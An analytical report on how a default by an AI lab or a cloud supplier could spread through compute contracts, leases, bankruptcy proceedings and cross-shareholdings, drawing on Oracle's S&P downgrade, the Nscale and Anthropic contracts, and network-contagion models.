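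American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it decides which contracts to keep. A bankrupt lab with popular models and too many commitments would still need computing power. It could keep its cheapest contracts and reject the others, leaving those suppliers to claim damages alongside the other unsecured creditors. A take-or-pay clause would then be worth much less to a supplier than its face value, even though the lab was still running.

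### The case for and against one big customer

*Customer Concentration and Loan Contract Terms* (Campello and Gao, 2017) found that American companies whose sales depended more on a few customers got bank loans with higher interest rates, more restrictions and shorter terms. The effect was stronger when the main customers were financially weak.

*Customer-Base Concentration* (Patatoukas, 2012) examined about three decades of American company accounts and found that suppliers with fewer, larger customers were more profitable on average. These suppliers spent less on selling and administration per dollar of sales and turned over their inventory faster.

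The two findings are compatible because a large customer can raise a supplier's average profit and still make a very bad year more likely. Shareholders benefit from the higher average, but lenders earn the same interest however good the year is and can lose money in a very bad one.

The age of the relationship seems to matter too. Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan (2016), in *Customer-Base Concentration, Profitability, and the Relationship Life Cycle*, found that customer concentration was associated with lower profits early in a relationship and higher profits later. They attribute this to suppliers spending heavily at the start to serve a particular customer. A cloud company that builds data centres for a lab spends far more before it earns anything than most of the suppliers in these studies, so it has more to lose if the lab leaves early.

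### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Oracle is in this early stage with OpenAI. On July 9, 2026, the rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk", which some investors are not allowed to hold. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026) details the reasons. Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, and OpenAI accounted for roughly half of it. S&P warned that if OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might be stuck with huge data-centre leases or have to find new tenants on worse terms.

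Moody's, another rating agency, had already pointed to the risk of Oracle's reliance on large commitments from a few customers in July 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle's AI deals bring revenue potential but raise credit concerns* (2025). Oracle's cash needs grew in 2026, when it raised its planned capital spending for the year ending in May 2027 to between $90 billion and $95 billion. S&P had expected $60 billion. It now forecasts that Oracle will spend nearly $42 billion more that year than its operations bring in.

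Oracle's leases make it more vulnerable to losing a customer. Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* reported in August that Oracle had signed about $260 billion in leases, some of which start next year. The S&P analyst Andrew Chang told Ranganathan that the leases run for 15 to 19 years, while customers sign for five years at most. Even if OpenAI pays every bill, Oracle will have to renew the contract or find another tenant while the lease still has ten years or more to run.

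OpenAI's contract is worth about $300 billion over five years and would bring Oracle an average of $60 billion a year. Oracle's debt of $129.5 billion was 4.3 times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which puts EBITDA at about $30 billion. Spread evenly over 15 to 19 years, the leases would cost $14 billion to $17 billion a year. On this rough estimate, if every leased site stood empty, rent would take about half of Oracle's current EBITDA, and interest at an assumed 5% would take another $6.5 billion.

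Oracle's older software business might therefore be able to cover the costs of the empty buildings for a while. It could not also pay for $95 billion of capital spending, so Oracle would have to cancel or delay most of its equipment orders and persuade investors to refinance its bonds as they came due. The calculation assumes that every site is empty, which is pessimistic because OpenAI is only about half the backlog. It also assumes that all of today's EBITDA is safe, which is optimistic. On balance, OpenAI's failure would be more likely to reduce Oracle's credit rating to junk than to bankrupt it straight away.

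Oracle has reduced its exposure by getting customers to pay for some equipment early or to supply it themselves. These arrangements cover $75 billion of hardware, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. If OpenAI supplied the chips in a building and then failed, Oracle would have no debt for the chips but would still owe rent on the building.

Oracle's landlords could also face trouble before OpenAI missed a payment. Ranganathan found that the terms of $14 billion of debt for a Michigan data centre depend explicitly on Oracle's credit rating, as does the interest rate on a separate $10 billion credit line. An Oracle downgrade caused by doubts about OpenAI could therefore raise costs further along the chain while every company was still paying its bills. The Eisenberg-Noe model doesn't capture this effect, because it spreads losses only after somebody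 fails to pay. The effect is closer to the jump in Jarrow and Yu's model, except that a downgrade triggers it instead of a default.

Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argues that the rating is still too high and quotes S&P as accepting that Oracle's figures are not investment grade today. S&P kept the rating because it expects the AI contracts to produce cash in their third to fifth years. Koharki also objects that S&P's forecasts for 2022 to 2028 have debt rising by 412% but interest costs by only 271%. For both to hold, Oracle's average interest rate would have to fall by more than a quarter while it became a riskier borrower. Timing may explain part of the gap, since money borrowed late in a year adds little interest that year, but probably not all of it.

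Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, goes further, arguing that Oracle's rating is six notches too high. Dubitsky puts Oracle's true debt at 9.3 times EBITDA, while Chang's estimate for S&P peaks at 4.4. Much of this disagreement is over how to treat commitments that have not yet started. Adding all $260 billion of leases to Oracle's debt would give a ratio of about 13 on current earnings, but that counts the rent on future buildings without any of the income from them. Whether it is fair to include that income depends largely on OpenAI, which by Dubitsky's count still made up about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog in November.

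### Why other suppliers of OpenAI fared better

Microsoft's backlog also depends heavily on OpenAI. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported a backlog of $678 billion, up 84% from a year earlier, or 25% excluding OpenAI. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* gives the year-earlier figure as $368 billion. If none of that came from OpenAI, 25% growth would bring the rest of the backlog to $460 billion, so OpenAI accounts for at least $218 billion, or 32% of the total. Its share is higher if the year-earlier figure already included OpenAI. In January 2026, Microsoft put OpenAI's share at about 45%.

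But Microsoft earns far more from other customers. Its operating income for the year to June 2026 was more than $155 billion, about five times Oracle's EBITDA. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers that don't develop frontier models. Losing OpenAI would remove a large part of the growth Microsoft expects but only a small part of its current income. Ranganathan reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each have debts smaller than one year's EBITDA.

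Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also use spare machines themselves, and S&P contrasted Oracle with them on this point, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. In October, Microsoft described its data centres as a "fungible fleet" whose capacity it can move between customers and its own products (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft could use those chips for Copilot, its AI assistant, whereas Oracle would mostly have to look for another customer. Microsoft would still lose money, since Copilot may not earn as much from the chips as OpenAI would have paid. S&P accepted that OpenAI's collapse would seriously damage the larger companies' balance sheets too, according to Dong (2026) of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

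### Could a supplier rent the machines to someone else?

The usual answer to these worries is that computing power is scarce, so a supplier could quickly replace a lab that failed. Good evidence supports this at present. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew 48% in the quarter to September 2026, even though some capacity that Microsoft leases arrived late. Anthropic has been paying well above the long-term price for capacity at short notice. If OpenAI failed because it had borrowed too much, people would still want AI models, and many of its users would move to Claude or Gemini, so Anthropic and Google would need more chips.

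The argument is much weaker if the lab fails because demand for AI has fallen. For example, a cloud company with four years left on a hypothetical contract paying $12 billion a year would still be due to receive $48 billion.

If one lab fails and the rest of the market is healthy, the machines might stand idle for six months and then earn 20% less. The cloud provider would lose $6 billion in the first six months and $8.4 billion over the remaining three and a half years, for a total of $14.4 billion, or 30% of what it was owed. If every lab cuts back at once, the machines might stand idle for 18 months and then earn half as much. The provider would then lose $18 billion while they are idle and $15 billion afterward, for a total of $33 billion, or 69% of what it was owed.

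A lab is most likely to default when reletting is hardest. An analyst who assumes a 30% loss because the market is healthy today, and multiplies it by the probability of default, will therefore underestimate the expected loss.

Most of the dangers S&P lists would affect many labs at once. PPC Land reports that they include labs losing access to outside funding, labs ending the subsidies that keep prices low for their customers, and businesses cutting AI spending because the returns disappoint. The supply of machines for rent is also growing. SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and S&P thinks Meta could rent out capacity too. In a slump, companies that built data centres for their own use would have more capacity to spare, and would offer it to the same few customers that Oracle was trying to attract.

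Research on other industries supports this concern. In *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) argued that specialised equipment sells cheaply in an industry-wide slump because the companies best able to use it are short of money too. *Does Industry-wide Distress Affect Defaulted Firms?* (Acharya, Bharath and Srinivasan, 2007) tested the idea on American defaults between 1982 and 1999. Creditors recovered 10 to 15 cents less on the dollar when the defaulting company's industry was in distress, and the effect was greater in industries with more specialised assets. An accelerator is useful for little except AI and loses value quickly as better chips appear, so recoveries could well fall further for a cloud company's lenders.

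The hyperscalers are the most obvious rescuers, but they may have less cash to spare than in the past. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027. Microsoft's free cash flow has so far stayed positive by its own measure, at $18.6 billion in the quarter to September. A hyperscaler could also free up cash in a slump by building less, and it might prefer taking over a finished data centre at a low price to building a new one. That would help the owner of a working site find a tenant, but it would do little for a supplier whose building is half finished or for the chip makers, who would lose the hyperscaler's cancelled orders.

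### The lack of a model for this chain

No published model appears to estimate how a lab's default would spread through its cloud suppliers to their landlords and lenders. The closest model, *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026), simulates what happens to banks when an attacker compromises a company that sells them AI services. It links 60 AI vendors to 220 banks, which also have 1,400 exposures to one another. The attack can spread between vendors that serve the same bank, and it disrupts the banks that depend on them. A badly affected bank passes losses to its counterparties, and a bank defaults when the losses reaching it exceed a set share of its capital.

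In Leytes's simulation, losses rose faster than vendors' criticality scores. Vendors in the most critical group had scores 3.1 times as high as those in the middle group, but caused average losses about 8.3 times as large. Leytes generated the data artificially and warns against reading the numbers as forecasts for real institutions. The simulation also models bank defaults after a cyberattack on a vendor, so it doesn't estimate what Oracle would lose if OpenAI stopped paying.

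Moody's has examined a broader financial shock in which the value of AI-related companies falls by 40%, according to Bloomberg's *AI 'Contagion Channels' Show Huge Economic Risk If Bubble Bursts* (2026). This shock hits the companies together, so it doesn't isolate the damage that one lab's default would do to the others.

Running the Eisenberg-Noe model on the real chain would require data on how much cash each company has, what it owes each of the others and when each payment is due. Anthropic's prospectus provides much of this for one lab, but OpenAI has published nothing comparable. The lenders behind many data centres are private funds that disclose little about individual loans.

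## How a failing supplier would cut a lab's computing power

If a cloud supplier fails, a lab mostly loses computing power, not money. Payment models such as Eisenberg and Noe's leave out this loss because they include only what companies owe one another. Economists who study supply disruptions instead use production models, in which the damage depends on how much a company can still make when one of its inputs runs short.

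### Production that stops and production that shrinks

A data centre needs both electricity and accelerators. With half its usual power it can do only half its usual work, even if every chip is in perfect order. Economists call this Leontief production, in which the scarcest input sets the limit:

output = normal output × min(fraction of input 1 available, fraction of input 2 available, …)

In linear production, each input adds to output separately, so a company that relies equally on five inputs and loses one still produces four-fifths as much as before. In Leontief production, losing any input completely stops output.

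Most companies need some inputs immediately and can manage without others for a while. A lab can't serve customers without electricity, but it could go for months without new labelled data. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) uses a production function that includes both kinds of input. A shortage of an essential input limits output as in the Leontief case, while a shortage of other inputs reduces it gradually. The model adds up deliveries of the same input from different suppliers, so a lab that rents equally from three clouds and loses one keeps two-thirds of its computing power.

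That describes serving customers fairly well, but a large training run is closer to the Leontief case. If a run needs 100,000 chips and a supplier withdraws 30,000 of them, the run stops until engineers adapt it to a smaller cluster or find replacement chips.

Diem and colleagues use this production function to calculate an economic systemic risk index (ESRI) for individual companies. The index estimates the share of a whole network's output that would be lost if one company failed and nobody replaced it:

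ESRI of company i = Σⱼ (company j's share of total sales) × (fraction of j's output lost when i fails)

To find these fractions, a simulation removes company i, works out how much its customers can still produce, does the same for their customers, and continues until nothing changes. It separately traces the lost orders back through company i's suppliers. Each company's loss is the larger of the two effects.

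In an invented example, a maker of cooling parts has sales of 10, all to a cloud company. The cloud company has sales of 60, all to a lab that has sales of 130 and gets half its computing power elsewhere. If the parts maker fails and the cloud company can't run without its parts, the network loses 10 + 60 + 65 = 135 of its total sales of 200. The parts maker's index is therefore 0.675, even though it has only 5% of the sales. The cloud company's index is also 0.675, because the parts maker would lose its only customer if the cloud company failed.

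The results for a real economy are similarly uneven. Diem and colleagues calculated the index for 91,595 Hungarian companies from value-added tax records for 2017. The failure of any one of the 32 riskiest companies would have affected about 23% of the network's output. Only 165 companies had an index above 1%, and the median was below 0.001%. About two-thirds of these 32 riskiest companies depended so heavily on one another that the failure of any one would have stopped the rest. The others were mostly small companies that supplied that group.

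The 23% figure depends heavily on which inputs count as essential, which Diem and colleagues decided by industry because no survey had asked the companies. When they treated every input as essential, 66 companies had an index of about 42%, and the high-risk group disappeared when they treated none as essential. The figure also assumes that no other company takes over the failed company's business, which becomes less realistic over time.

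No one appears to have calculated such an index for the AI supply chain. It would probably exaggerate the immediate effect of a halt in chip production, because installed chips would keep running. The Hungarian results still suggest that a lab should look beyond its largest contracts, because its computing power may depend on a small company it never deals with directly.

### Why two suppliers for every input may not be enough

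An obvious defence is to have more than one supplier for each input. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, show how this defence can fail abruptly in a long supply chain. In their model, every product needs m customised inputs, and a company has n possible suppliers for each. Any one supply relationship works with probability x. If each supplier is itself able to produce with probability r, the company's own chance of being able to produce is:

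R(r) = (1 − (1 − x r)ⁿ)ᵐ

A supplier delivers with probability x r, since it must be able to produce and the relationship must also work. All n suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability (1 − x r)ⁿ, so the company gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − x r)ⁿ. It needs all m inputs, so it can produce with probability (1 − (1 − x r)ⁿ)ᵐ. The calculation starts with basic goods that anyone can buy, for which r = 1, and applies this formula once for each later stage of production.

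The table gives the chance that a company at the end of the chain can produce, if every product needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each:

| Chance that each supply relationship works | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | Almost 0% |

After 20 stages, lowering the chance that each supply relationship works from 90% to 85% reduces the share of companies that can produce by 10 percentage points, and lowering it from 85% to 80% reduces that share to almost zero. In an extremely long chain, the share drops from 79% to almost zero when the chance falls below 27/32, or about 84.4%.

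Second suppliers are still very valuable. With only one supplier per input, fewer than 1% of companies could produce after five stages, even if 90% of relationships worked. But a backup supplier only helps if it is working when the main one fails. When many companies at one stage have stopped producing, an input's two suppliers are more likely to have both stopped, and the problem gets worse at each later stage.

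Companies also tend to spend too little on reliability, because each one pays the full cost of strengthening its own supply relationships while its customers get part of the benefit. Elliott and colleagues find that an economy can therefore settle at the threshold, where a planner would never leave it. A small shock to every relationship could then cause a collapse. In one of their examples, credit tightens slightly, and companies that had only just qualified for loans can no longer deliver.

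This is a plausible danger for neoclouds, since many of them need loans from the same kinds of lender. But the AI chain probably has between five and ten customised stages, so the model implies a steep decline rather than a sudden collapse. Some of the model's assumptions are too optimistic for this chain. It draws each company's suppliers at random from a very large number of small firms, whereas two clouds that serve the same lab probably both depend on TSMC. It also leaves out large companies that could rescue a supplier they needed, which makes it too pessimistic in that respect.

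### What storms and earthquakes did to customers

Economists can use natural disasters to measure how losing a supplier affects its customers, because storm damage to a company is unrelated to demand for its products. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) examined about 30 years of major disasters in the United States. When one hit a supplier, sales growth at its customers fell by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points. Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2022) later found a similar drop of about three points.

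In Barrot and Sauvagnat's sample, each dollar of sales that suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales among their customers. The customers' sales did not rebound afterwards, which suggests they lost the business for good. Their share prices fell by about 1%. Their other suppliers lost sales too, since a company that lacks one part has less use for the rest.

The losses were significant only when the damaged supplier made something specific. Barrot and Sauvagnat counted an input as specific if it was a differentiated product or if its supplier spent heavily on research or held many patents. Google's TPUs meet all these conditions. For a lab, Nvidia GPUs in a neocloud's data centre are closer to a standard product, because many companies rent them out. A lab could therefore replace a neocloud more easily than Google in an ordinary market, but in a shortage it might not find other GPUs to rent.

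The damage can also travel more than one step. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of the 2011 earthquake in Japan through records covering about half of the country's private and listed companies. They compared companies linked to the disaster area with companies further away in the supply network:

| Link to a company in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, in percentage points |
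|---|---|
| Bought from it | 3.8 |
| Bought from one of its customers | 2.8 |
| Sold to it | 3.1 |
| Sold to one of its suppliers | 2.1 |

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, but Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. They estimate that the reduction would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

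The disaster studies are a better guide to what happens if the machines stop than to how likely a neocloud's bankruptcy is to stop them, so their numbers don't estimate what a lab would lose in a bankruptcy. An earthquake destroys machines, while a bankruptcy changes who owns them and who gets paid. A bankruptcy also usually comes with more warning, so customers have time to move. This may help explain why Hertzel and colleagues found no clear fall in the share prices of bankrupt companies' customers.

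### What happens to a neocloud in bankruptcy

In the United States, a neocloud that couldn't pay its debts would most likely file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code and keep operating, as a bankrupt lab would. As soon as it files, an automatic stay prevents creditors from collecting debts from before the filing or seizing the company's property without the court's permission. A lender couldn't immediately repossess the chips, so the lab's work would probably continue at first.

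The lab also generally can't cancel the contract just because the supplier has filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract says it can. While the supplier decides whether to keep or reject the contract, the lab pays for the hours it receives. The supplier can often delay this decision until the court approves a reorganisation plan, although the lab can ask the court for an earlier deadline. If the supplier rents the building, it normally has 120 days to decide whether to keep the lease, or 210 with an extension, so the lab would usually learn within seven months whether the supplier was keeping the site.

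To keep a contract, the supplier must make up for its past defaults and show that it can meet its future obligations. If it rejects the contract, the rejection counts as a breach, and the lab has an unsecured claim for damages instead of computing power.

The supplier gains most by rejecting the contracts priced furthest below the market, which are the ones the lab most wants to keep. Suppose a lab has three years left on a contract for 100 million accelerator-hours a year at $3 an hour, and the market price has risen to $4. By rejecting the contract and renting the machines to someone else, the supplier earns an extra $300 million. The lab has to spend an extra $300 million to replace the hours. If unsecured creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, the lab gets back only $60 million. If the market price had instead fallen to $2, the supplier would keep the contract and the lab would have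 to keep paying $3.

A lab that leases a building directly has more protection than one that buys cloud services. If a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease, the tenant can generally stay for the rest of the term, a right that cloud contracts don't normally include. Anthropic Direct may therefore be safer in this respect than an ordinary cloud contract, if its agreements with data-centre owners legally count as leases.

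Lenders also influence the outcome, because neoclouds commonly pledge their chips as security for loans. A lender can ask the court to lift the stay or to make the neocloud compensate it for the chips' falling value while the stay lasts. The chips can lose value quickly. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites an index of short-term rents for Nvidia's H100 chip that dropped about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. Feeley argues that pledged chips lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans, and that a failed neocloud's most valuable assets would be its sites with a working power supply. Lenders may be more patient while computing power is scarce and the chips earn good rents.

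The chips may also belong to a special purpose vehicle, as in some of the financings that Epoch AI describes. If the vehicle defaults but doesn't file for bankruptcy itself, the automatic stay from its parent's bankruptcy generally doesn't protect the chips. The vehicle's lenders could then take control of them, though they would have good reason to keep a paying lab connected.

A bankrupt neocloud can also sell its business as a going concern, with the machines running and the staff in place. The court can let the buyer take the assets free of the old debts, and the buyer can choose which customer contracts to take over. Secured lenders can bid with the debt they are owed instead of cash. Hyperscalers and labs could also bid, so a lab's competitor might buy its supplier.

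### The machines survive, but at what price?

The specialists Kulp interviewed are not very worried about a supplier failing, and one expected a "typical restructuring" with little effect on customers. But a customer paying less than the market price could face a price increase, since whoever takes over the machines has every reason to charge more. Another specialist suggested running the most important work at two providers at once, which is expensive.

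One analyst told Kulp that a customer using a neocloud only for training could move to another, perhaps with some delay. That may be true for a company training a small model, but a lab that needs tens of thousands of matching chips in one place would have far fewer alternatives.

A customer can lose computing capacity even when its supplier survives bankruptcy. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that also housed machines for other companies, filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022, kept operating and left bankruptcy in January 2024. But within weeks of filing, according to press reports, it switched off more than 37,000 machines belonging to one customer, the crypto lender Celsius, after a dispute over electricity charges. Celsius was bankrupt itself and had not paid the disputed charges, so a lab that pays its bills would be in a stronger position.

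No neocloud bankruptcy appears to have been reported as of early December 2026, although a small private company could fail without much publicity. The nearest thing to a default at a large neocloud came in late 2024, when CoreWeave broke some terms of a loan. According to press reports, it had not missed a payment, and the lenders waived the breaches.

Investors are more worried now. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15% in November, according to Patience. That suggests borrowing has become very expensive for at least one large neocloud. Cape Fear Advisors report that Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost completely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. Musk is not a neutral observer, because his company SpaceX competes with neoclouds to rent out computing power.

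### Anthropic's conditional capacity

Tighter credit would most harm capacity that suppliers have not yet built. In Anthropic's first amended prospectus, $213.8 billion of its commitments, or 24% of the total, are conditional or already terminable. The conditions include financing and a supplier's ability to obtain a building or regulatory approval.

Anthropic also added a risk factor about suppliers that depend on outside financing or credit support to buy chips and build capacity. Anthropic warns that if that money becomes unavailable or more expensive, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Only non-delivery is a complete loss, and all four can happen without the supplier going bankrupt.

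The conditions differ by contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that the AMD commitment depends on agreeing terms, including pricing and financing. Nscale has to use its "best efforts" to find financing. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) links Anthropic's contract with Lambda to a Texas data centre that Hut 8, a former crypto-mining company, is developing. This is probably the site for which Lambda missed its lease deadline. Anthropic's capacity there would depend on Hut 8 as well as Lambda.

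Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027. A problem with these contracts would therefore affect growth in 2028 and later more than next year's computing power. The $4.3 billion is also too small to include the SpaceXAI contracts, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Anthropic probably left them out because neither side can give notice until 2027. If so, Anthropic could lose considerably more capacity without any supplier breaking its contract than the $213.8 billion suggests.

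Under these conditions, Anthropic doesn't have to pay for capacity that a supplier never builds, but it also goes without the computing power it planned to use. An analyst worried about Anthropic's debts could therefore reasonably leave out some of the $213.8 billion, while one worried about its computing power should ask how it would replace the missing machines.

### From Microsoft's cancelled project to Anthropic's capacity

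Nscale, a British neocloud, is an example of how trouble could spread from one customer's project to another's. In October 2026 Microsoft, its biggest customer, cancelled an agreement to rent capacity at a planned data centre in Loughton, near London, where Nscale had intended to install 23,040 Nvidia GPUs by early 2027. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that grid officials had told Nscale they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Nscale also had cooling leaks, regulatory problems and a fire at a site in Norway.

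The cancellation could lead new investors to pay less for Nscale's shares or ask for more proof that it can finish its projects. Nscale had filed confidentially to sell shares in the United States only a month earlier. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "We will require additional capital to fund our business."

Funding problems could then affect Anthropic, which agreed in August to rent capacity at Nscale's West Virginia campus. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the term as six years, so the contract is worth up to about $7.4 billion a year. If Nscale tries hard enough to find the financing but fails, it may still have met its "best efforts" obligation, and Anthropic might have no claim for damages.

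There is no public evidence that the Loughton cancellation has delayed the West Virginia campus, and the direct loss was fairly small. Loughton was to hold about 12% of the roughly 200,000 GPUs in Nscale's $24 billion agreement with Microsoft, worth perhaps $2.8 billion if value is proportional to the number of chips. Nscale says its other contracts with Microsoft are unaffected. The problem at Loughton was a lack of electricity, which is little evidence about the power supply in West Virginia. Lenders may also care more about Anthropic's promise to pay for the West Virginia capacity than about a lost project in England.

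The effect can shrink at each step. Suppose the Loughton cancellation raised the West Virginia financing's chance of failure from 20% to 30%, and that the campus was to provide 6% of Anthropic's computing power in 2028. Anthropic's expected loss would rise by 0.6% of its computing power (10 percentage points × 6%), but if the financing did fail, Anthropic would lose the full 6%. These percentages are invented, and the true ones would depend on loan terms that Nscale and its lenders have not published.

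A failure at Nscale could also reach Anthropic through Microsoft, which rents machines from Nscale and sells computing power to Anthropic. If Microsoft plans to use Nscale's sites to serve Anthropic, the failure could affect two of Anthropic's contracts. Neither company has said whether Microsoft plans to do this. Microsoft has more data centres and money than Nscale, so it would have a better chance of covering the gap.

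### Losing 30% of a lab's computing power

Suppose a supplier that provides 30% of a lab's computing power shuts down. The lab replaces half of the loss at a steady rate over the next quarter and the other half only at the end of the year. Its computing power falls from 100% of normal to 70%, rises to 85% by the end of the first quarter and then stays there until the end of the year. The average shortfall is 22.5% in the first quarter and 15% in the other three:

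computing lost = ¼ × 22.5% + ¾ × 15% = 16.9% of a year's total

This is about the same as losing all of the lab's computing power for two months. The lab's managers would still have to decide how to divide the shortage among training, customers and safety work.

If the supplier goes bankrupt but its machines keep running, the lab's costs could rise without any loss of computing power. Suppose the lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, $3 billion of it with this supplier. If the supplier rejects the old contract and offers a new one at a price one-third higher, the lab pays an extra $1 billion a year for the same computing power.

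If the supplier fails before it has built anything, the lab's computing power would grow more slowly but never fall below its starting level. Suppose the lab planned to double its computing power over the year at a steady rate, and this supplier was to provide 30% of the increase. The lab would finish the year at 170% of its starting level instead of 200%, and would lose 10% of the computing power it had planned to use that year. For a neocloud that fails in the next year or two, higher prices at finished sites and delays at unfinished ones seem more likely than a complete shutdown of working machines.

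All these figures assume that only one supplier fails and only one lab needs replacements. If tighter credit brought down several neoclouds at once, labs would compete for the same spare machines. In the shutdown example, suppose a second lab of the same size suffers the same loss and each gets half the available replacements. Each lab then recovers only to 77.5% of normal after the first quarter, and its loss for the year rises from 16.9% to 23.4%, or nearly three months of computing.

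## When suppliers invest in, lend to and guarantee their customers

Several suppliers of computing power also help finance the labs that buy it, a practice known as vendor financing. A supplier may buy the customer's shares, lend it money, or guarantee its debts by promising to pay its lenders if it can't. The customer's failure can then hurt the supplier twice. If Anthropic went bankrupt, for example, Amazon would lose both the payments it expects for computing and the value of its stake in Anthropic.

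### Firms that own parts of one another

Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, model firms that hold shares in one another. A firm's total value is:

total value of firm i = i's own assets + Σⱼ (fraction of firm j that i owns × total value of j)

Adding up these totals counts some assets twice, because a firm's assets also raise the value of any firm that owns part of it. The model therefore works out what each firm is worth to investors outside the network:

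value to outsiders = total value × (1 − fraction owned by other firms in the network)

Suppose a lab has assets of 100 and a chip maker has assets of 200. The chip maker owns 20% of the lab, and the lab owns 10% of the chip maker. Including these stakes, the lab is worth 122.4 and the chip maker 224.5, which add up to 347. The shares held by outsiders are worth 98 and 202, which add up to the companies' combined assets of 300, excluding the stakes.

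Each firm also has a failure threshold. If its value to outsiders falls below the threshold, it fails and loses more value, perhaps because customers leave or it has to sell assets in a hurry. Suppose the lab's own assets fall by 40. Its value to outsiders drops to 65.3 and the chip maker's to 194.7. If the lab's threshold is 70 and failure destroys another 30 of its assets, the chip maker's value drops further, to 189.2. A chip maker with a threshold of 190 would fail too, even though it could have survived the lab's original loss.

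### Why a few partners can be worse than one or many

Elliott, Golub and Jackson distinguish integration in such a network, which is the share of each firm that other firms own, from diversification, which is the number of firms that share is spread across. As diversification increases, contagion can get worse before it lessens.

As an invented example, take 100 firms, each 40% owned by its partners in equal parts. A failure destroys 50 of a firm's value, so its partners lose 20 between them. Any firm that loses more than 8 also fails. Counting only these direct losses, one initial failure has the following effect:

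| Partners per firm | Loss to each partner | Firms that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2, arranged in a ring | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |

When each firm has one partner, the firms form separate pairs and the damage stops at the second firm. When each has two, every firm is connected to the rest, and each loss is still large enough to make the next firm fail. When each has four, each loss is too small to do so.

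A common shock can undo this protection. If an AI slump had already cost every firm 4, a further loss of 5 would make any of them fail, and all 100 would fail even with four partners each, as long as the links connected them all. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a second bank fails despite having ten partners because the banks' investments are correlated. *Systemic Greeks* (2018) simulated firms that hold one another's debt and found that diversification could reduce contagion but never prevent it completely.

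At least seven companies in the AI supply chain own shares in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), they include Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, which joined its May funding round. All seven would suffer in an AI slump, but most are far from failing. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) at $238.7 billion at the end of September. A 40% fall in their value would give Amazon a paper loss of about $95 billion, but it wouldn't have to pay anyone that money.

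The estimate is also uncertain. Anthropic valued the same notes at $15.7 billion less than Amazon did on the same date.

### Dense links and large shocks

When a firm doesn't pay its debts, the firms it owes may be unable to pay theirs. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that dense links between financial institutions make the system more resilient to small shocks but more fragile when shocks are large.

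Suppose ten firms each have spare capital of 10 and owe one another large, equal debts. One firm loses 60. It absorbs 10 itself, and the other nine share the remaining 50, so they lose about 5.6 each and survive. If the firms had instead formed two separate groups of five, only four firms would have shared the 50. Each would have lost 12.5, and the whole group would have failed.

If the loss is 120, the dense network does worse. Each of the other nine firms loses about 12.2, so all ten fail, whereas five would survive if the firms were in separate groups. The turning point is a loss of 100, the dense network's total spare capital.

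The AI supply chain has two loose groups, one around OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle and the other around Anthropic, Google and Broadcom. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to press reports Amazon has too. These links help the industry absorb one bad contract, but they could also spread a very large loss from one group to the other.

The firms may create more of these links than is good for the system. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a bank can account for the risk to its immediate creditors and still ignore the effects beyond them. Nvidia, for example, has good reason to worry about losing money on a guarantee. If those losses made it cut its support for a neocloud, the neocloud's landlord could be harmed too, but Nvidia has less reason to consider that harm.

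### When a guarantee weakens as the borrower does

A lender faces wrong-way risk when its exposure grows, or its protection weakens, as the borrower becomes more likely to default. A lender takes on this risk when a chip maker guarantees its customer's debt, because a slump in AI demand would hurt both companies.

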